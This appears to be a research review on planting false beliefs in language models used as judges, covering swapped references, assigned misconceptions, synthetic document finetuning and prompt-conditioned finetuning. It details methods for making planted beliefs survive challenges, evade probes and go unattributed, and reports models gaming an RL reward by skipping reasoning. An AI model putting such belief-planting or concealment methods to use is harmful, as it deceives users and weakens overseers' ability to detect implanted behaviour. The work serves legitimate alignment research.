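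Reasoning makes GPT-4o do worse on SciQ, which is hard to reconcile with the good results of GPT-5 and the larger thinking model. Perhaps a model trained to reason is better at staying on the task, whereas GPT-4o uses its reasoning to check the facts. The experiment doesn't test this.

### Belief or obedience

A swapped reference tests whether a judge follows a grading instruction. The prompt calls the reference the "gold target" and asks whether the candidate agrees with it, which a judge can decide without any view on how many campuses there are. GPT-5's 95.3% is therefore not evidence that it believed the false answers. The leaks are more informative, because a judge that names Shere Khan has kept its old knowledge.

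A reference also applies to only one question. Suppose a judge is told that the right answer to "How hot should the oven be for a cake?" is 450 °F. When the same judge grades an estimate of a bakery's energy use, we should expect it to assume 350 °F, because the reference doesn't cover that question. This doesn't affect the reward as long as every training question has its own wrong reference, but an experimenter who writes a false answer for each question is nearly setting the verdicts by hand.

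To separate belief from obedience, an experiment needs an instruction that conflicts with the false text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Task Matters*. They first found out what a model consistently answered, then showed it a passage that agreed with or contradicted that answer. In one task, the model was supposed to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that answer implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

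If GPT-5.2 had obeyed its instructions, the three scores would have been about the same. Instead, the plausible passages moved its answers, which looks more like persuasion. This doesn't show that the model would accept cakes at 450 °F, because the questions and plausible passages came from datasets in which more than one answer is defensible. GPT-5.2 didn't fully obey in the reverse task either. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it did about 31 points worse with implausible passages than with ones it agreed with.

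Sun and colleagues also tested a judge directly, after noticing that one of their source datasets relied on one. People and GPT-4o graded the same 50 answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders and 0.90 among the humans. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the candidate answer repeated this advice. GPT-4o noted that the answer said yes but marked it wrong because the advice was false and dangerous.

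Fifty answers is a small sample, and the toothache case involves a claim that is both false and dangerous, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to the harm rather than the falsehood. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be more biased as judges, based on how GPT-5.2 did at answering questions. But they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite.

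### Told to hold a misconception

An experimenter could assign the judge a false belief and have it infer the answers that follow, instead of supplying a wrong answer to each question. The closest evidence comes from education research, where developers want language models to play students with particular misconceptions. These simulated students answer questions rather than grade answers, but they show how often a model answers correctly despite its assigned misconception.

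A false belief stated in the prompt seldom holds with the strongest models. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about what short programs print. Each model had to answer as if it held a stated misconception, such as that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". A student who believes this expects an error when a program checks whether an empty list has any items "and" then looks at the first one, but Python stops when the first check fails.

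| Model | Gives the misconception's answer | Gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-coder, 30B | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.3% | 55.0% |

Qwen3-coder's written reasoning starts from the misconception, then drops it and solves the problem correctly. Yeltekin attributes this to training on large amounts of correct code. Consistent with that explanation, the general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size gave the right answer much less often (11.6%). But the pattern does not hold in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. At 7B, the coding version gave the right answer 33.3% of the time and the general version 55.0%.

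These models chose from a list that included the misconception's answer, so they only had to recognise it. The task is much harder without a list. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) described a mathematical misconception to nine models and asked them to apply it to a problem. One misconception is that √(a² + b²) equals a + b, which makes √(3² + 4) come out as 5 instead of about 3.61. The models produced the intended wrong answer 32.3% of the time, although they solved 65.7% of the problems correctly when asked to. Qwen3-80B with thinking produced it 53.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 6.7%. Not every failure is a leak, since a model can also misapply the false rule and reach a third answer.

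Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of rewording problems. They showed the models one worked mistake and asked what the same student would answer next. The models were right 56.1% of the time when the new problem had the same form as the old one, and 40.5% of the time when the form changed, for example from a formula to a story about walking eight blocks east and three north. Every model did worse when the form changed. A judge that had learned a false rule from an example might therefore apply it to formulas but not to word problems.

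A model that gives the assigned wrong answer may still be working from the right one. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, studied 240 reasoning traces in which models wrote wrong options for multiple-choice tests. The models typically solved the problem correctly, then introduced an error into the solution. Giving them the correct answer in advance made their wrong options 8% closer to those written by human experts. In an example from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had to explain how a student got 4 in a problem about plastic spoons when the correct answer was 10. It reached 10, then added a step to force 4. These tasks ask for a deliberate error, so it is unsurprising that the models use the correct answer.

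Challenges are much more damaging than rewording. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer. A simulated teacher then addressed the misconception behind the error, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. A real student should switch to the correct answer mainly in the first case. The score is the rate at which the model switched to the correct answer after relevant feedback, minus the average of the other two rates. A score near 0 means the content of the feedback made no difference.

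Most scores were close to 0 and none exceeded 0.14. On a set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-80B, with thinking enabled, switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after relevant feedback and 95% of the time after each other kind of feedback. Some models dropped the misconception right after writing a coherent defence of it. Stronger models were worse at staying in role, because they could solve the problem on their own as soon as they had a reason to.

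The prompt in this experiment contained the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had less support for the wrong answer than a judge with an explicit false belief would have. A teacher's correction is also a strong cue that a judge doesn't normally receive, though the policy's answers might provide a similar one. An answer that argues for 350 °F and explains why hotter ovens burn cakes gives the judge a reason to return to its original knowledge, unlike a bare "350 °F".

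Training makes an assigned misconception more stable than prompting does. Do and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of students who give up a misconception only after relevant feedback, and its score on the arithmetic problems rose by 0.555. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, found that training on generated reasoning errors made models more accurate at producing the wrong answer a given misconception leads to.

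## Training a model on synthetic documents that assert a falsehood

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches a model a false claim less directly than fine-tuning on wrong answers, which shows the model exactly what to say. The documents don't have to show anyone answering a question or grading an answer. If the method works, the model learns the claim as it learned its other knowledge and applies it to tasks that the documents never mention.

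Earlier projects had used such documents to tell models about their own training. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., April 2025) turned this into a general method for changing what a model believes and measured how well it worked.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The process starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It fills in details that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Besides the oven details, the description for the cake claim includes professional bakers using frozen butter and adding olive oil, vinegar and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter.

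In the version that Slocum and colleagues used, the remaining steps are:

1. A language model brainstorms types of document that might mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
2. It turns each type into ideas for specific documents.
3. It writes the documents, at about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).
4. It criticises and revises each document.
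5. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
6. They fine-tune the target model to predict the next token of these texts, which is how language models learn from text in the first place.

A standard run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

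The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim where it isn't relevant. The model sees the tag before each synthetic document but isn't trained to write the tag. It learns both what the documents claim and that texts about the subject follow the tag. One false claim was that an expert committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Without these precautions, a model trained on that claim could mention Relyvrio when someone asked about choosing a career in health policy.

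### Four measures of belief

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models on 12 false claims. Four were about events after the models' training data ended, four were about earlier events, and four were egregious, including the claims about cakes and gravity. The team used four tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, knowledge | Pick the planted answer from four options |
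| Multiple choice, true or planted | Choose between the true answer and the planted one |
| Open question | Answer freely; another model decides which version the answer fits |
| Two descriptions | Read an account of the true world and one of the false world, and reason about which is more likely |

The models adopted a wide range of claims, but not the most egregious ones. The test with two descriptions was the hardest, and scores on it fell with each less plausible group of claims.

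Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Models declined to answer open questions about events about 50% of the time before training and 20% after, and Wang and colleagues left these refusals out. For events after the models' original training data ended, models sometimes preferred the false version even before this training, probably because the team had picked surprising events. A model that has never heard of the $500 billion Stargate project may well find the false version, a $5 billion project named Gateway, easier to believe.

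### Twenty-four claims and three methods

In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues extended this work to 24 claims, which they planted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island, Middle Island | Contradicts basic knowledge |
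| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two other methods. One was prompting, for which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one.

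The other method was AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly. It treats a layer of the network as a store of associations, in which a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" acts as a key. The edit links this key to 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To protect the model's other knowledge, AlphaEdit allows only edits that barely change the layer's response to a large sample of Wikipedia text.

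Direct editing suits a fact that fits in one short sentence, but these claims were whole stories. The researchers had to break each story into single sentences and edit them in one by one. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding that information makes the sentence longer, and the edit then attaches to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Editing in many rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help. The edited models often learned one part of a claim but not the rest.

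### Applying the claim elsewhere

SDF and prompting both produced models that used the planted claim in practical tasks, in questions about its consequences and in rough estimates. Both were less reliable in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed at all three. SDF trained the models only on English documents about the claim, but they held to it equally well in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

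One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked each model to estimate the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programmes in the northeastern US that combine psychology with finance. The model trained with SDF attributed the growth of such programmes to the invented research and estimated $66 million, including some revenue from research partnerships. The prompted model also mentioned the false theory but estimated $23 million. The edited model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. A single set of answers can't show that the belief caused the difference, but it does show that a planted claim can appear in an answer about a distantly related subject.

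These tests count generic responses differently, which may explain some of the difference between their belief rates. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the true or the false version of the world. In practical tasks, the researchers told it to mark generic responses as ambiguous, then excluded them from the belief rate. In questions about consequences, a response that didn't mention the false version usually counted as belief in the true one, which lowered the rate.

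### Scrutiny and debate

When the researchers challenged the models, those trained with SDF kept the false belief more often than those that were only prompted. In one test, a system prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected the models trained with SDF, but many of the prompted models went back to the truth. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns and pointed out contradictions. Most prompted models conceded, while the models trained with SDF often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the universe context.

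The researchers also wrote scenarios in which a wrong answer would hurt someone. Models trained on subtle claims or on events before the cutoff mostly still gave the false answer, whereas a model instructed to pretend that a claim was true often stopped pretending.

Evidence from an apparently reliable source weakened belief in the planted claim much more than argument did. Belief fell sharply when a simulated web search returned a full description of the facts. A search result that described the false version moved the original model about as far toward the false claim. Both results suggest that models defer to authoritative text in their context, whatever they learned before. A judge's context includes the policy's answer, so SDF doesn't remove the risk that a well-argued true answer will bring back the judge's old knowledge.

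### Using a false law and marking it wrong

The critique test, in which a model looks for mistakes in a text that agrees with the planted claim, is the closest to a judge's work. On this test, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity rejected the law it had used in physics problems. In Wang and colleagues' work, Claude 3.5 Haiku had also used the law in physics problems, but it recognised that the law was wrong when it read the two descriptions side by side.

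Suppose a physics question asks what happens to the attraction between two bodies when the distance doubles. Under the true law, the force falls to a quarter, and under the planted law it falls to an eighth. A judge that believes the planted law answers "an eighth" when asked directly. But when a policy gives the same answer and states the formula behind it, the judge may recognize that the formula is wrong and reject the answer. The policy then loses reward even though the judge would have given the same answer.

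Wang and colleagues' tests differ in whether something prompts the model to consider that the fact may be fake, and in whether the model is allowed to reason before it answers. A model solving a physics problem only has to use a formula. A judge has to decide whether an answer is correct, which gives it a reason to check the formula, and many judges also reason before giving a verdict. A high belief rate on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reward the planted claim.

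The critique prompt states that the text contains something false, while a grading prompt leaves that open, so a judge may leak less often than the critique test suggests. But the model was somewhat better at spotting the falsehood when told that a different language model had written the text than when told that the text was its own. Judges usually grade another model's answers, so this part of the test applies to them. Slocum and colleagues didn't have their trained models mark answers as correct or incorrect, so their results don't show how often such a judge would leak.

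More plausible claims survived the critique test much better. When asked to find the error in a text about the vote, the model trained on the Kansas claim gave a confused account of whether courts had blocked a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model found the error at once and wrote that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

Some judges compare two answers and choose the better one. In the most similar test, which presented two full descriptions, neither synthetic document finetuning (SDF) nor prompting produced high belief rates for egregious claims. A judge comparing a 350 °F recipe with a 450 °F one could easily revert to its earlier belief about the right temperature.

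An experimenter who needs a judge with a steady error would do better to plant the claim about Roman concrete than the one about cakes. False claims about events after the training cutoff hold even better, but a policy with the same cutoff wouldn't have learned the truth about those events either. If it learned the false version from the judge, that wouldn't show that it had given up a true belief.

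### Longer reasoning

GPT-4o tended to override an unrelated wrong reference when it reasoned before grading. Slocum and colleagues tested whether reasoning also undermines a belief planted with SDF. They trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six claims and made it think longer in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested deeper analysis, told it to imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a full working day, and forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case, they also encouraged the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

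None of this consistently lowered the belief rate. The model changed sides within a piece of reasoning at most 10% of the time. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one answer about baking cakes, it noted that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on the false figure of 450 °F.

The likely explanation is that SDF changes the knowledge the model reasons from, whereas a wrong reference contradicts knowledge the model still has. But the researchers tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 tokens, because the model just repeated itself after that. Current reasoning models can think usefully for much longer. Slocum and colleagues also point out that models may not yet have learned to question their own beliefs, and that later training could change this.

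Among open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the planted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. Among the GPT-4.1 models, they were strongest in the largest. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

### What the network represents

A model could give false answers while still representing them internally as false, as Mallen and colleagues found with their "Bob" models. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary statements, half of them true, then applied it to statements about the planted claims. They counted a claim as believed if the probe classified the planted version as true and the real one as false. By this measure, both SDF and prompting worked for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

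Prompted models passed this test but gave up their claims under pressure. A judge could therefore seem to believe the falsehood when tested with an ordinary probe, but still draw on the truth when it has to grade an answer.

The researchers then built a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not planted to train and test the probe. They trained it to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. They included the planted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising synthetic material. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it could not tell any of the events after the cutoff, or three of the five events before it, apart from genuine knowledge.

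That doesn't prove the model disbelieved the others. The researchers found signs that the stricter probe responds to falsehood, but also to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal or surprising something sounds. The synthetic documents use words that express surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to those words. This wording also makes planted claims easy to find, because a model asked whether it has any surprising beliefs will often name the one it was trained on.

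### What makes planting work

The documents' consistency and directness matter more than their realism. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague about the claim, contradicted the universe context and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief rose substantially when Claude revised the documents to agree with the universe context or to state its content more clearly. Making them look more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous experts, invented experts or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

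A correction by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. In June 2025, they added that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted that context. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. The notice lowered belief only in egregious claims, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. Training the model on chats in which it had to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the belief. This result is relevant to the objection that a model with a planted belief may only be pretending to hold it.

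A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about the claim as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. A judge trained on paraphrases could therefore repeat the false claim when asked about it directly, then rely on the true fact when estimating a bakery's energy use.

Models usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims took more documents. One such claim was that programmers routinely write a comment saying "ignore below" and reviewers then skip the code that follows. Belief in this claim was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training many times on 2,000.

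Researchers can partly predict how well training will instill a false claim by giving the model multiple-choice questions beforehand and measuring the probability it puts on the false answers. Across the 24 claims, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in results on most of the tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

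Adding the false claim to a trained judge's prompt as a reminder may help or hurt, depending on the claim. Slocum and colleagues combined training with such a reminder and found slight gains for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, but significant losses for egregious claims. Reminding a model that cakes bake at 450 °F may make it doubt the claim.

### Knowing the claim without using it

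Even a well-planted claim may have no effect on the task at hand. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, describes this as one of their biggest difficulties. Their models could recall the planted information when asked, but it didn't affect their reasoning or actions in the evaluation.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses expressed different attitudes on directly related questions, but behaved as before on loosely related questions and in practical tasks. These results may not contradict those of Slocum and colleagues, because the 2026 study measured sentiment. A model can accept a fact about factory farming without changing what it recommends, whereas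 a false belief about oven temperature affects its recipes much more directly.

The Apollo team's remedies mostly reverse the precautions in the standard recipe. To make the model bring up the claim more readily, they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. They also wrote documents closer to the task. If the test was to rewrite a program in TypeScript, a general document about European regulators preferring cautious code might have no effect, but one about what those regulators require in TypeScript programs could help. Putting the evaluation's prompts in front of the training documents was most effective, but it badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation.

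The same approach could be used for a judge, though nobody in these studies tried it. The documents might include marking guides for cookery schools, or reports of examiners who failed a student for baking at 350 °F. But as the documents come closer to showing verdicts, the method becomes more like fine-tuning on flipped labels, and a wrong verdict becomes weaker evidence of a general belief.

### What else the training changes

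A model that believes a false claim should also change its beliefs about what follows from that claim. For example, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* suggests that a model trained to believe astronomers discovered a planet in 2025 might also become more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. Slocum and colleagues found that a planted belief in inverse-cube gravity affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

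SDF also changes beliefs unrelated to the claim. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it makes models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, a problem they call reality drift. They asked models whether various people, companies and products were real or fictional, and measured the probability of "real". In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing an AI system with a particular habit, such as promoting itself. This raised the probability from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter, and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*.

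They also measured how consistent the model's preferences were. They asked it to choose between pairs from a list of 500 items and estimated the probability P that it would prefer one item to the other. The score for each pair is |2P − 1|, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain choice, and decisiveness is the average over all pairs. Nutter and colleagues then repeated the tests with five false facts, closer to what a mistaken judge would need. All scores are out of 100:

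| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false facts | Capability | Gap between real and made-up things | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| After SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| After SDF, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| After grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

SDF planted the claims well but reduced the model's capability by 15 points and its decisiveness by more than half, and stopping the training early barely helped. Wang and colleagues had found no such loss in the models they trained on false information about dangerous topics. Apollo's researchers did see lower scores on standard tests. Their gpt-oss-120b also degenerated into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its responses, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. The damage evidently depends on the model and how it is trained.

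Grafting, in the last row, is Nutter and colleagues' remedy. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text, then turn it into an assistant in a second stage known as post-training. SDF normally comes after both stages and disturbs what the second one taught. In grafting, researchers apply SDF to the base model, record how its weights change, and add that change to the finished assistant:

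grafted model = assistant's weights + change that SDF made to the base model's weights

Grafting avoided most of the damage in the table but produced a slightly weaker belief. In the experiments on habits, the weakening was sometimes greater. Llama-3.3-70B scored 42.5 for showing the trained habit after grafting, compared with 74.6 after ordinary SDF. Grafting also requires access to the base model, which developers don't always release.

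The tag from the standard recipe also offers some protection against reality drift. In the experiments on habits, the average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to made-up things being real fell from 58.8% to 27.7% with the tag, but the model also showed the trained habit less. An experimenter who drops the tag to make a judge act on the planted claim should therefore expect more reality drift.

These side effects can alter a judge's verdicts on every subject. A judge that is more likely to believe invented people and institutions are real may accept answers that cite them. A policy trained against it could then learn to make up sources, even though the judge was only supposed to be wrong about cakes. If the experimenters compared this judge with the original model, they would blame the cake belief for errors caused by the training's side effects.

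The clean judge in such an experiment therefore also needs to be finetuned on synthetic documents, equal in number and written in the same way, that correctly say to bake cakes at 350 °F. This requires no new technique, because Slocum and colleagues had already used the same pipeline to plant 20 true facts for their stricter probe.

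## One model that takes any false fact from its prompt

Ordinary SDF needs two training runs for each false claim, one for the judge that is taught the claim and one for a clean judge, so comparing ten false beliefs means training twenty judges. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to use one model instead. They trained it to treat anything in a marked part of its prompt as true, then tested it on claims it had never seen. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF.

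### A thousand claims, each in front of its documents

The documents are much like those of ordinary SDF. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false claims in 31 fields, from astronomy to cooking, divided equally among the four grades of plausibility that Slocum and colleagues used. The main training run used 1,025 of these claims, with about 485 documents for each. Some documents state the claim outright, and others take it for granted or mention it in passing.

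The new part is the system prompt in front of each document, which contains the document's claim inside a tag labelled "facts". In one example, the tag contains the claim that the Juno space probe found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. The essay that follows begins "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot". The model has the tag in its context but learns to predict only the essay, and it can predict the essay better if it treats the claim as true. Ordinary SDF also uses a tag, but its tag is the same for every document and contains no claim.

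Training on documents alone had a serious flaw. The model came to accept false claims even when there was no tag, at a rate of 56% or more. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added examples that teach the model when to leave its answers alone. Applied to the cake claim, the mix works like this:

| What the tag contains | Question | What the model should answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cakes bake at 450 °F" | How hot should the oven be for a cake? | 450 °F | Makes it use the tagged claim |
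| "Cakes bake at 350 °F" | The same | 350 °F | Keeps the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood |
| Nothing | The same | 350 °F | Keeps the tag alone from changing answers |
| "The Great Red Spot has disappeared" | The same | 350 °F | Keeps the claim out of unrelated answers |

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, also had to be low. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, and all three produced the same level of belief within 64 steps when the tag contained a false fact. But only the lowest rate kept belief at its original level when there was no tag. At the two higher rates, the model had probably begun to store the claims in its weights, as in ordinary SDF, instead of reading them from the prompt.

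### Acting on a claim without naming its source

A model can use a tagged claim and still treat it as something it was told, so Sutradhar and Roger don't count responses that name the prompt as their source. In one test, the untrained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted on the tagged claim in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the prompt in only 8%.

A response that passes the strict count is still weak evidence of belief, because a model can follow an instruction without mentioning it. The count also depends on what the grader counts as a mention. For one response that passed, the tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The question asked how long after Facebook's founding this was, "based on this account", and the model's reasoning attributed the date to "the given account". That phrase follows the question's wording, but a stricter grader could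 have counted it as a mention and failed the response.

### How belief grows with the number of claims

To see how much training the method needs, Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of claims from 100 to 10,000, with 100 documents for each. Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about new claims rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training claims and 86% with 10,000. An appendix gives lower figures for belief without naming the source, about 54% with 100 claims and 76% with 4,000, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact levels.

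The growth is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in claims adds about the same amount, around 10 percentage points by the first set of figures. Going from 100 claims to 1,000 takes 90,000 more documents, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes another 900,000.

Writing more documents about the same claims helps much less. With only 40 training claims, the strict belief rate was 21% with one document per claim, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The model has to learn a general rule about the tag, and many documents about one claim are probably poor evidence for it.

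All of these test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so the model might have learned to accept only claims written in Claude's style. Sutradhar and Roger checked this with 50 claims from two public datasets. People had written some of them, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan", and others were altered facts about well-known people, such as the claim that the film star Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. Strict belief in these claims rose from about 16% with 100 training claims to about 60% with 4,000. The rule therefore carries over to claims from other sources, but this takes more training.

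Qwen3-8B came close to models trained by ordinary SDF when it had to work out a claim's consequences or make an estimate. In one case, the tag contained the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. Asked how old the company was, the model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28.

It did worse than ordinary SDF on events after the knowledge cutoff. This is surprising because the model has no knowledge of such events that would contradict the claim. One possible reason is that ordinary SDF provides thousands of documents about an invented event, whereas the tag provides one sentence.

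The trained model also fell behind when the user pushed back. In this test, the model first says whether the tagged claim is accurate. The user then challenges it twice, first saying that reliable sources contradict the claim, then that authoritative references state the opposite and the model should correct itself. The claim counts as held only if the model asserts it at the start and after both challenges. On a set of 80 claims, the original Qwen3-8B held the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. This is a large improvement, but a judge whose belief gives way in about half of conversations would be erratic.

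The larger Qwen3.6-27B gave a different result. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it acted on the tagged claim about 90% of the time and usually stated that it was following the tag, but its strict belief rate never rose above 20%. Sutradhar and Roger expect belief to be harder to install in more capable models, which have more knowledge and are better at detecting a conflict. Developers now often use judges that are far more capable than either of these models.

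### Looking for words like "false" inside the model

Since answers alone can't separate belief from compliance, Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the network. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). At each token, every layer of a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, which later layers turn into a prediction of the next word. The lens estimates which words h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text:

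word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The matrix J records how a small change in h changes the last layer's numbers, averaged over many texts and positions. W is the model's own conversion from the last layer to word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list indicate what the model is ready to output, though they may never appear in the answer.

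Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-ranked words and counted how many were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistake". They did this while the model wrote its answer and also at the end of the tag, where it has just finished reading the claim. A score of 1 would mean that, on average, one of the top ten words was about falsehood. At the end of the tag, the scores over the middle layers were:

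| Model | What it has just read | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | A false fact | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | A true fact | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact from its own training | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | A new false fact | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | A true fact | 0.010 |

The original model seems to detect the false fact as soon as it has read it. The model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF reacts to a false fact as it does to a true one, as ordinary SDF models do with the claims they were trained on. This is better evidence of belief than the answers alone, since we might expect a model that only answered as if the claim were true to still detect that it was false.

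Another possible explanation is that training made the model less likely to register falsehoods at all. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by putting simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The original model scored 1.74, and the trained models scored between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with almost zero inside the tag. Most of the drop therefore occurs even without the tag. The tag lowers the scores further, but the low scores in the table partly reflect a general loss of suspicion towards the system prompt.

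The readout also did not predict which claims the model would defend. Across the 80 claims in the push-back test, the rank correlation between a claim's falsity score while the model answered and how often the model held on to the claim was only 0.03. Under questioning, the model was as likely to give up a claim that had produced no words for falsehood as one that had.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that well-practised processing may bypass the part of the network it reads. Following the tag may be processing of this kind after half a million training examples. Gurnee and colleagues also worked mainly with large models and averaged J over 1,000 texts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger used 24 short ones. Refitting the lens on each trained model did not change the results, so the low scores at least do not come from using a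 lens fitted before training.

### Training the model not to mention the prompt

After prompt-conditioned SDF, the model still used the claim but named the prompt as its source in many responses. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt and earned a reward for acting on the tagged claim without naming its source. The reward also favored answers close to the original model's when the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant.

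The first versions of this reward went wrong easily. One gave credit for responses that referred to the prompt indirectly. Belief reached 95%, but on direct questions about new claims, between 78% and 93% of the believing responses cited the prompt. Another version required at least 200 characters of reasoning, and the model learned to meet the minimum without reasoning much. At a higher learning rate, it stopped reasoning almost entirely and scored a perfect belief rate, since a model that writes no reasoning can't mention the prompt there.

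A KL penalty did not solve these problems, because even a weight (β) of 0.01 kept the model too close to its starting point to adopt the belief. Sutradhar and Roger set β to zero and instead used ordinary instructions and mathematics problems, with the original model's answers as the standard, to keep the model from drifting.

In the final version, strict belief for claims from the two public datasets rose from about 55% to at least 74%. The training also helped when the tag contained a news article or policy document instead of a sentence. Before this stage, Qwen3-8B's strict belief was 77% with sentences but about 40% with documents, because it cited the documents more often. Afterwards, it was at least 69% in every format.

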